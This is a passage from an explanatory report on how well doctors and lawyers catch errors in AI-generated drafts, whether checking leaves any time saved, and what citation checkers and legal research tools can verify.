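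With the system's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Unlike most reviewers who receive a finished draft, these physicians had already worked out and recorded an answer, which may make people less likely to defer to software.

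When the physicians saw no support in the citations for the system's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions, but they did so in only 8 of 23 when at least one cited passage seemed to support the wrong answer. No passage could have established a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage may deal with the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Readers can then treat the citation as a substitute for the check it should prompt.

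That result is tentative because the numbers are small and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians may have been unsure about some questions from the start, which would have made them more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds.

In other settings, experts defer less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which the advice was right, so the experts must have given in to wrong advice at a higher rate. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

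A professional who catches few of the software's errors may still make fewer mistakes than one who works alone if the software is usually right, as the dermatology results show. But required review is meant to improve on the software's output. In the dermatology study, the assisted physicians were no more accurate than the system alone, so they must have rejected its correct answers at least as often as they corrected its wrong ones. *AI Consilium* cites two other trials in which physicians working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model.

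### Why skilled readers miss errors

People have limited attention and tend to use less of it where they expect no trouble. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) used this to explain failures in aviation, medicine and military work. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished automation bias from complacency, a tendency to rely on the machine. They traced both to how people allocate attention.

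Expertise therefore offers only partial protection. A doctor may know how a blood clot presents and still not apply that knowledge to a reply that looks routine. *Black Box Warning* describes the same difficulty with older machines, in a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood.

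Attention also declines over a long, uneventful task, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suggest that this contributed to their result, because most of the 18 drafts were sound and people grow more complacent as a machine proves more reliable. This is plausible, but their study was not designed to isolate this effect. A direct test would place the same error early in the sequence for some doctors and late for others.

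Rare errors are harder to find for a related reason. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Someone who has looked at many images without finding anything may stop searching each one sooner without meaning to. The reviewer in Lijo's model instead chooses to spend less time on each draft because errors have become less common.

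If the effect carries over from images to text, the experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Biro and colleagues used drafts of which 22% contained errors, and Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of their recommendations, but errors may well be less common in real drafts.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Chen and colleagues (2024) found signs of it among cancer specialists, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Research identifies pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*. Six radiation oncologists wrote replies to questions from invented patients, and later edited replies drafted by GPT-4. In length and content, the edited replies were closer to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors had written.

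The doctors often kept the educational material in GPT-4's drafts, perhaps because it was good. But the drafts were less directive than the doctors' own replies. If sent unedited, 7.1% of them could have put a patient at risk, most often because they failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently. A doctor who improves such a draft sentence by sentence may never consider replacing the whole reply with an instruction to go to the emergency department immediately.

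Anchoring doesn't always appear when doctors use AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial at working clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who didn't, and found no detectable difference in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These physicians were seeing patients rather than approving a ready-made text, so they had their own source of information. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians tended to agree.

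Fluent writing may make all of this worse because, as Naito notes, people tend to believe text that is easy to process. The medical experts in *The detectability paradox* rated AI-generated reports 4.6 out of 5 for quality and distinguished them from human reports with only 60% accuracy, but the study did not test whether they could find errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning and AI, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Researchers could test it by putting the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one.

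Adding an explanation to the output does not reliably reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research suggesting that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. People also defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A direct link to the patient's latest blood test might therefore help a reviewer more than three paragraphs of reasoning about it.

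### Which errors expertise helps with

Experts resist wrong advice better than beginners do. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

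| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well with correct suggestions, but experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The high error rate and the simulated software make it risky to apply the exact percentages to a hospital.

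Experts can also be very good at finding errors. Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents (doctors still in training) caught 80.0%. By comparison, the physicians in Biro's study caught about a third.

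The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. The radiologists were proofreading reports, while the primary care physicians were answering patients and had to notice errors as they did so. The kind of error probably matters too, since a report that mentions the left lung in one line and the right in the next contradicts itself, and a reader can see that on the page. But a typo in a medicine's name is also visible on the page, and at least 13 of Biro's 20 physicians failed to correct one. Comparing two different studies can't settle the matter, but it suggests that people find more errors when their task is to look for them.

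Even experienced reviewers cannot find some errors without checking the source. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated patient records. An AI-generated summary said that a patient's medication dose was raised because of "worsening control" of their diabetes, which is a sensible reason to raise a dose. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had been raised because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Knowing a lot about diabetes could even make the invented reason more convincing, because it is what a specialist would expect to read.

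Lawyers have the same trouble with misrepresented court decisions. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with American public defenders, one participant gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, but a lawyer who reads the case will find that it doesn't. An experienced defender might find the answer suspicious, but would have to read the decision to be sure.

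The errors above, and others from earlier examples, differ in what a reviewer needs to find them.

| Error | Can an expert find it from the draft and the request alone? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a medicine's name | Yes, by reading closely | Usually nothing |
| No urgent advice for signs of a blood clot | Yes, if the patient's message describes the signs | Usually nothing |
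| Outdated vaccine guidance | Only if the expert knows the current guidance | The current guidance |
| Invented reason for a change of dose | Rarely | The patient's record |
| Invented court case | Sometimes, in a field the expert knows well | A database search |
| Real case cited for the wrong rule | Sometimes, in a field the expert knows well | The text of the decision |
| Binding decision left out | Sometimes, in a field the expert knows well | Fresh legal research |

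A rule that requires a qualified reviewer but gives them no access to the sources leaves most of the table's lower rows unchecked.

### How little is known about lawyers

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that a lawyer cannot find omissions by reviewing the output, "even in principle", and so has to redo the research. This is slightly overstated, since a specialist will sometimes notice that the leading case is missing, but it is fair for lawyers working in an unfamiliar field. Williams cites a New York judge who sees neglect of controlling appellate decisions as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

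Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, also points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to catch the failure. No published trial appears to have had practising lawyers review AI drafts with planted errors, so applying the doctors' detection rates to lawyers would be guesswork. Lawyers might do much better than the doctors at catching invented cases, which a quick search exposes, but no better at catching omissions.

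The closest experiments used students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with a retrieval tool, with a reasoning model (a language model that works in steps before answering) or without AI. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with the retrieval tool contained fabrications at about the same rate as work done without AI, while the reasoning model introduced new ones. Some of the reasoning model's fabrications therefore remained after whatever checking the students did. But the finished work does not show how many fabrications the students removed, so their detection rate is unknown.

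A later University of Minnesota trial of about 100 law students, described by Midwest Frontier AI, compared those who used AI from the outset with those who used it only as a final editor. In the second group the software reviewed the students' work, so that group's results don't measure how well people spot errors in a draft they are given.

### Whether the skill will last

Review depends on experienced people, and using AI may make that experience harder to gain. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about the operators of automated industrial plants. The machine does the routine work, while an operator monitors it and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but the operator now gets little practice. The first operators to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned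 running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

A senior doctor who reviews AI-generated replies today has probably written thousands of replies herself. A doctor who starts work next year may write very few, and so have less practice at deciding when a stomach ache needs an ambulance. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the software was wrong. Their years of practice are the obvious reason, though perhaps not the only one.

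The evidence that generative AI is already eroding such skills is much weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a model as an answer engine may lose the habit of listing possible diagnoses themselves, but it relies partly on viewpoint papers and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve immediate diagnostic performance, which doesn't show how trainees perform without that help afterward. Research on other knowledge work, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, found that fluent assistance left people with a strong sense of understanding but the lowest actual learning. Researchers would have to test trainees without the software, before and after months of using it, to find out whether the same happens to doctors or lawyers.

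## Does checking leave any time saved?

Professionals who draft with AI usually hope to save time, but checking the draft uses up some of the time saved. If a proper check uses up all of it, a doctor or lawyer can save time only by checking less than the rule requires. Several hospitals have timed this for messages to patients, and the average saving has been close to zero, though other tasks look more promising.

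### The break-even condition

AI drafting saves its user time only if

prompting + checking + (chance of a correction × correction time) < writing unaided

Suppose a doctor needs 4 minutes to answer a patient's message, including a look at the patient's chart (the numbers are illustrative). The clinic's software drafts replies automatically, so she spends no time prompting. She reads each draft in 1 minute and spends 2 minutes comparing it with the chart. Three drafts in ten need a 3-minute correction, which adds 0.9 minutes on average. The total is 3.9 minutes, so the drafts save her an average of six seconds per message. If more than a third of them needed correcting, writing the replies herself would be faster.

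If she skips the chart but still makes every correction, she spends 1.9 minutes and saves 2.1, nearly all of it by not checking. In practice she would save more, because she would miss some errors and spend no time correcting them.

Fixing those errors can take more time than she saved. If a missed error takes ten hours to fix, as in Lijo's model, one extra missed error in every 300 messages would cancel out the two minutes she saves on each. A colleague may have to spend those ten hours, weeks after she saved the time.

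A checked draft should be compared with an equally careful reply that the doctor writes herself. A doctor who answers from memory without AI takes less than 4 minutes, but she also skips the chart, so her time isn't a fair baseline.

### Three hospitals that timed the replies

Hospitals can measure much of this because their record systems log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Stanford Health Care gave 162 clinicians access to draft replies by GPT-4 in a five-week pilot in the summer of 2023, which had no control group. On average, the clinicians used 20% of the drafts. They took 260 seconds per reply before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be chance, and neither reading time nor writing time changed significantly.

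Saving time is harder when clinicians use few of the drafts, because they have to look at each one to find out whether it is any good. If that takes 10 seconds and a clinician uses one draft in five, each draft she uses must save 50 seconds of writing to make up for the time spent checking all five.

A study at UC San Diego had a better comparison. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments continued without drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%. Writing time fell by an estimated 5.9%, but the uncertainty range included anything from a 17% fall to a 6% rise.

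These changes are small in absolute terms. The first physicians to get drafts typically spent 26 seconds on a message before starting to reply, and 31 seconds once they had drafts. Two drafts printed in full in the paper are 103 and 160 words long. Reading 100 words takes 25 seconds at around 240 words a minute, a common estimate of reading speed, so five extra seconds is too little to read such a draft properly. The physicians may have skimmed or ignored many drafts, or read them only after choosing to start from them, when their reading would be logged as writing time.

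*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 919 messages from 100 clinicians at a Dutch teaching hospital in Groningen. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept almost none of its text.

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
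| Started from the draft and kept at least a tenth of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started from the draft and kept less than a tenth | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Clinicians who kept the draft's text spent 19 more seconds before starting to write and 14 fewer writing, and the four-second difference in total time was not statistically significant. (These times are medians, so the parts need not add up to the total.) Their replies were also longer, 54 words against 34, which could be a benefit if patients want more explanation, but the researchers did not ask them.

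The Groningen clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the table can't show what effect the drafts had. They probably kept the better drafts, which would make drafting look faster than it is, but they may also have used drafts for messages that needed a longer answer, which would make it look slower. The researchers also excluded replies with more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing, about 4% in each case, because these probably reflected interruptions, though some may have been the most careful checks.

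These trials used models from 2023 and 2024. Better drafts should need fewer corrections, but reading them and comparing them with the chart would still take time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. It reports low use in real clinics, edits to nearly all the drafts and inconsistent time savings.

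### What the Dartmouth study measured

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's press account of a much larger study from July 2026, reported that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than they would need to write the replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) repeated the claim in its headline, though its text includes the caveat that nobody had measured clinicians' time prospectively.

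Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did not time anyone in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They began with 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients of a rural hospital system, used about 144,000 of these to train models, and tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. They tested commercial models only on the set of 100, which contained partly synthetic messages. The press account describes a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the hospital system did not let the researchers use their models on live messages.

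To estimate how much a clinician would edit each draft, a program compared it with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. The program counted text found only in the draft as a deletion and text found only in the clinician's reply as an addition. By this measure, the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%.

Even when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced the edits by only 24%. The measure therefore counts ordinary differences between competent clinicians as corrections. A real reviewer might well send a sound reply that she would have written differently, so the study probably overstates how much editing clinicians would do. But it also leaves out the time for reading and checking, which even a perfect draft requires, so it can't show whether drafts increase or reduce the total time.

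In the Dartmouth account, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says physicians he works with report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would help substantially only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% might take longer than starting afresh. These figures are impressions, and the team plans to measure actual editing time in future work.

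The study gives better evidence of why some drafts are slow to correct. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, against 34% for clinicians. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested changing her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A small edit can't turn that advice into that question, so the doctor has to discard the draft, and the time spent reading it is wasted. Developers may be able to fix part of this, since the researchers' training method raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%.

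### Is reviewing a new burden or a relief?

Some clinicians and researchers object that review is an extra job, even when the total time stays the same. Sarah Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers, warns of doctors "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". A physician in the San Diego study complained that the drafts created more work and always recommended an appointment, although many of the clinic's patients needed urgent help. Another liked the drafts but worried about missing inaccuracies because of a busy workload. A doctor writing her own reply looks up what she needs as she decides what to say, but to review a draft she has to understand someone else's text and search it for mistakes that may not be there.

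Yet clinicians often report that the drafts lighten their work. Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the Stanford pilot, the average score for work burden fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and reported exhaustion also fell. Twelve of the 13 comments about time were positive, although the logs showed no time saved. Eight primary care pharmacists used the drafts most and were the most enthusiastic group, but their average time per reply rose by 54 seconds. With so few people the rise may be chance, but it shows that a user's impression can differ greatly from the measured time.

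Editing may be less tiring than writing, which would make the drafts worth having even if they save no time. But fewer than half the clinicians in the pilot completed both surveys, and the novelty may have improved their mood. Reviewing can also feel easier because the reviewer checks little. The physicians in the simulated inbox described earlier mostly trusted the drafts and missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. To find out whether the work feels easier because editing is less tiring or because clinicians check less carefully, a hospital would have to measure workload and missed errors in the same clinicians.

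AI drafting helps most with tasks that take much less time to check than to write. The careful analyst in Lijo's thought experiment checked every figure and still saved nearly an hour on the brief. Replying to a request for a repeat prescription is the opposite kind of task. One Stanford clinician would normally have answered with a short sentence, but the software produced almost a whole letter.

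Clinical notes seem closer to Lijo's brief. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a meta-analysis, pooled 17 studies that included the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing. Documentation time fell notably in 16 of them, and the exception was a study of patient messages. A doctor has usually just heard what the note describes, so she can check much of it from memory, and a note often takes longer to write than a message. The size of the saving is uncertain because results varied widely and some studies used fictional cases. There were also signs of publication bias, meaning researchers may not have published disappointing results.

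### The verification-value paradox in law

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, makes the stronger claim that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible, because any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output (*The Verification-Value Paradox*, 2025). He attributes this to the software, which has no connection to reality and does not reveal how it reached its answer, and to lawyers' overriding duties to be honest and not mislead the court. He calls the idea a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025).

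*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025), a practitioner's reply to Yuvaraj, objects that he has no timing data. It argues that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, even with verification. It also says that lawyers who research with a general-purpose chatbot are using the wrong tool. Both Yuvaraj's claim and the claim that editing is faster need timing data, and the reply doesn't provide any either.

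Suppose a brief takes ten hours without AI: four to find the cases, three to read them and three to write. AI does the finding and the writing in minutes. The lawyer then spends three hours reading every case it cites and an hour on corrections, so she saves about six hours. The practitioner's best point is that the reading adds no time, because the lawyer would have read the cases anyway.

But she has not yet looked for cases that the draft left out. Williams argued that this means redoing the research. In this example, that would take another four hours and reduce the saving to two, or 20% of the work. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) mentions people who keep asking when AI will take 20% off their legal bills. On the invented figures used here, the saving would be just enough to do that, but two more hours of corrections would eliminate it.

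A lawyer commenting on the Slaw article adds that an invented case takes longer to check than a real one, because nobody can find it. But a database search usually shows quickly whether a case exists. Finding a real case that supports the same point takes longer, as does concluding that there is none and rewriting the argument.

The practitioner also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on. The commenter says he has never seen this in more than thirty years of practice. For lawyers who don't read their cases, proper checking would add hours to every brief. They would then find that AI saves them no time, mainly because they had already been saving those hours by skipping reading they should have done.

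Yuvaraj's hypothesis is thus most plausible for research in an unfamiliar area, where finding the right cases is most of the work and the lawyer has to search again to check the result. It is less plausible for a letter explaining a settlement the lawyer negotiated herself, which she can check against what she already knows. Law Journal Newsletters makes a similar distinction between low-stakes tasks, which are easy to verify, and core legal work, which is not.

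### When drafts multiply and reviewers do not

The discussion so far has assumed that the person who uses the software also checks its output, but in many organisations one employee generates a document and another reviews it. An employee who generates a report in 20 minutes instead of two days can record a large saving, even if an expert then spends three days correcting it. The break-even condition therefore has to include both people's time.

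Tate and Yang report that a document's creator used to do about 80% of the work and its reviewer 20%, but that the creator now does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. These figures come from their account of an industry panel, not from measurements. The reversed shares also do not prove that reviewers spend longer on each document. If a report used to take 80 hours to create and 20 to review, and AI cuts creation to 5 hours, the reviewer still spends 20 hours but now does 80% of the work, and the organisation saves 75 hours.

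Reviewers become overloaded when the creator spends those hours generating more reports. One person can now produce 16 reports in 80 hours, and reviewing them at the old standard would take 320 hours. If the organisation still has only 20 hours of reviewer time, each report gets an hour and a quarter, which is the overload that Naito's inequality describes. Journals have the same problem if submissions grow faster than the supply of peer reviewers.

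Managers may make this worse by cutting staff because they expect AI to save time. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang of a goal to use AI tools to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the engineers who leave are the ones who could check the software's work, the company will have more to review and fewer people to do it. A hospital could make a similar mistake by booking extra patients because it expects AI drafts to free up its doctors' time.

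### How often people check

Surveys of the public suggest that many people check AI output selectively. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, using an open-ended question about whether, why and how they checked the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 24% said they rarely or never checked and 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. The true share who always check may be higher, because some who answered with a plain "yes" may also check every time, or lower, because people tend to overstate good habits.

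Some respondents kept the time saving by not checking, because they felt that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. One said they used it to be quick and that checking was "an extra step". Others skipped the check for unimportant tasks, which is reasonable if an error would do no harm.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious. This saves time and catches errors that look wrong, but it misses an invented reason that sounds medically sensible, or a real case cited for the wrong rule. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot.

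These were members of the public. Professionals with a legal duty to review may be more careful, but they may also have less time. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers named lack of time as one barrier to thinking critically about AI output at work.

The evidence from law also comes mostly from people who are not lawyers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for legal advice. A minority described verifying the advice. Most did not mention doing so, though some of those people may have checked without saying it.

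*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The experience may have made them more careful, or careful students may find more fabrications because they look for them, while students who never check may not notice any.

Hospitals could get better evidence from access logs, without asking anyone. The logs that Tai-Seale and colleagues used record time-stamped actions, so a hospital could count how often a physician opens the patient's chart before sending an AI-drafted reply. Opening the chart doesn't prove that the physician compared it with the draft, but a physician who never opens it has not checked the draft against the record.

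## Do reviewers have tools that can be relied on for checking?

Some software drafts from real documents, which should leave reviewers fewer errors to find, and some flags mistakes in a finished draft. The evidence, mostly from law, suggests that these tools are good at confirming that a source exists but much worse at confirming that it supports the sentence citing it.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works and fails

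A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation also gives it documents to consult. Suppose a lawyer asks whether Missouri forbids sleeping on state land. The program converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches its database for documents with similar embeddings. It may combine this with a keyword search. It then gives the model passages from those documents along with the question. The model uses both to write an answer, and the product links the answer to its sources.

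Each step can go wrong, as *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) showed with products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research. The program may fetch the wrong document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. The case's text probably resembled the question, because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. Similar wording is a poor guide to relevance in law, because a decision on exactly the right point may come from the wrong state or have been overruled.

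The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters's main research tool, cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, it reported that a court had recognised users' rights over their digital creations, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

AI tools sometimes cite a real source that contradicts their claim. Lexis+ AI stated that a new Missouri law made sleeping on state land a crime, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. A lawyer who saw the link but didn't open it would probably feel reassured. Similarly, the dermatology physicians described earlier were more likely to give up a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support the wrong one.

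Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the lawyer gets no source for the statements most likely to be wrong.

### The 2024 test of legal research tools

To measure how often such errors occur, Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they could not later pick ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to three products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on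 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rate therefore includes fabrications, misrepresentations and other factual mistakes. An answer counted as incomplete if the product refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
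|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched the rate of Lexis+ AI largely because it so often gave no complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. The table provides little information about omissions, because the graders marked true answers as correct even if they addressed only part of the question.

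The vendors used a narrower definition. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and later explained that it was promising only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not perfection. Under this definition, a link to a real case counts as hallucination-free even if the case contradicts the answer. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool which cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would also meet that standard.

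Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research three times, so their first results covered only the company's more limited product, Ask Practical Law AI. That product searches articles by the company's own lawyers, not court decisions, which explains many of its incomplete answers but doesn't excuse the false ones. The company provided access to the Westlaw tool after those results came out, and that tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

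The hallucination rates should also be read with answer length in mind. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. A longer answer has more places to go wrong, so the share of false sentences would be much lower than the share of hallucinated answers. The products were most accurate on questions with a false premise and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers actually ask, so these trick questions did not inflate the rates.

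These figures are for software from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers tested the first. No comparable independent test of the versions on sale in 2026 appears to exist. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's law library, still gave 17% to 33% as the rate for legal research systems, citing the study's 2025 journal version. Newer models probably misread fewer cases, but they still can't read a decision that the search didn't retrieve.

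### What court records show about newer products

The fullest record of a recent failure is *Hill v. Workday* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California about a brief filed that July. The lawyer who signed the brief testified that she had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI tool that was new to her firm. She had asked a paralegal to review the citations, and the paralegal missed a fake one. The lawyer said she had meant a real Kentucky case with the same name and suggested that the citation had gone wrong in copying. The judge found this highly improbable because the court, date and docket number were all wrong too, and he thought the citation looked like an AI hallucination. But he made no finding on whether it came from CoCounsel, another AI tool or a copying error, because the lawyer should have checked it in any case.

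In a second order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), which dealt with the firm's owner, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the fake citation partly to the use of AI. The owner testified that he had read the vendor's accuracy disclaimer, but that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the program could hallucinate. If his account of that conversation is accurate, the firm bought the tool believing that it had less checking to do.

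Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It lists CoCounsel as the tool used in *Hill v. Workday*. It also lists LexisNexis's Protégé for three invented cases in *Chaney v. Transdev* and LexisNexis for seven in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, both decided in April 2026.

Such an entry does not prove that the product invented the cases. The lawyer may also have used a general chatbot, or may have named a respected product because relying on it sounds more careful than relying on ChatGPT. Even a firm's senior lawyers may not know what a colleague used. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a supervisor who believed his firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, and a junior lawyer who had falsely denied using AI.

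The database can't supply a failure rate for any product either. On 8 May 2026, 46 of its 50 most recent entries named no specific tool, and nobody has counted the briefs that lawyers wrote with each product without incident.

### What a citation checker can establish

A citation checker finds each citation in the finished draft, separates the case name, volume, page, court and date, and looks them up. Some checkers also compare quotations with the source word for word. Services such as KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis show how later courts have treated a case. After the fake citation in *Hill v. Workday*, the firm adopted a checker called Clearbrief and also told staff to read every cited case. Charlotin has built a checker called PelAIkan, so he has an interest in the demand for such software.

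A reviewer who checked the fake citation in the *Hill v. Workday* brief by searching only for the case name would have found the Kentucky case and might have accepted the citation. Comparing the court, date and docket number would have exposed the fake. According to the court, the brief also misrepresented a real case, *Mir v. L-3 Communications*, and no look-up would have caught that misrepresentation.

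| Check | What it can establish | An error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | The case exists | *Robers*, cited for the opposite of its holding |
| Match the quotation | The words appear in the source | The defendant's announcement, quoted as the court's view |
| Look up later treatment | Whether the database shows that a later court overruled the case | A valid case that describes an older, overruled one |
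| Read the source | Whether the source supports the claim | A binding decision that the draft leaves out |

The third error occurred in the researchers' trials of Lexis+ AI. When asked about abortion law, the tool relied on a case that still had a positive signal from Shepard's, but the passage it used described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Similarly, checkers for research papers can confirm that a paper with a given title and authors exists, but not that it found what the draft claims. All these checks also need something to compare the draft with, so they can't verify a consultation note if nobody kept the recording.

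Even the legal databases are not fully reliable. In June 2023 a New York judge attached an invented case to his order sanctioning the lawyers who had cited it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added the text of the fake case with working links, some of which led to other fakes. Both removed it within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake citation to a real case with the same volume and page number. They now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented authorities, and Lexis is introducing a system to stop such links.

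A checker can do harm if reviewers treat a clean report as a substitute for reading. Suppose the 50 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts are 25 invented cases, 15 misrepresentations and 10 omissions. A perfect citation checker finds the 25 invented cases and leaves the other 25 errors. A lawyer who tries to read every cited case would also discover the invented ones and might catch 10 of the misrepresentations, leaving 15 errors. If she skips the reading because the checker's report is clean, 25 errors remain instead of 15. She would do better to run the checker first and spend the time it saves on reading the cases.

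### AI as a checker of AI

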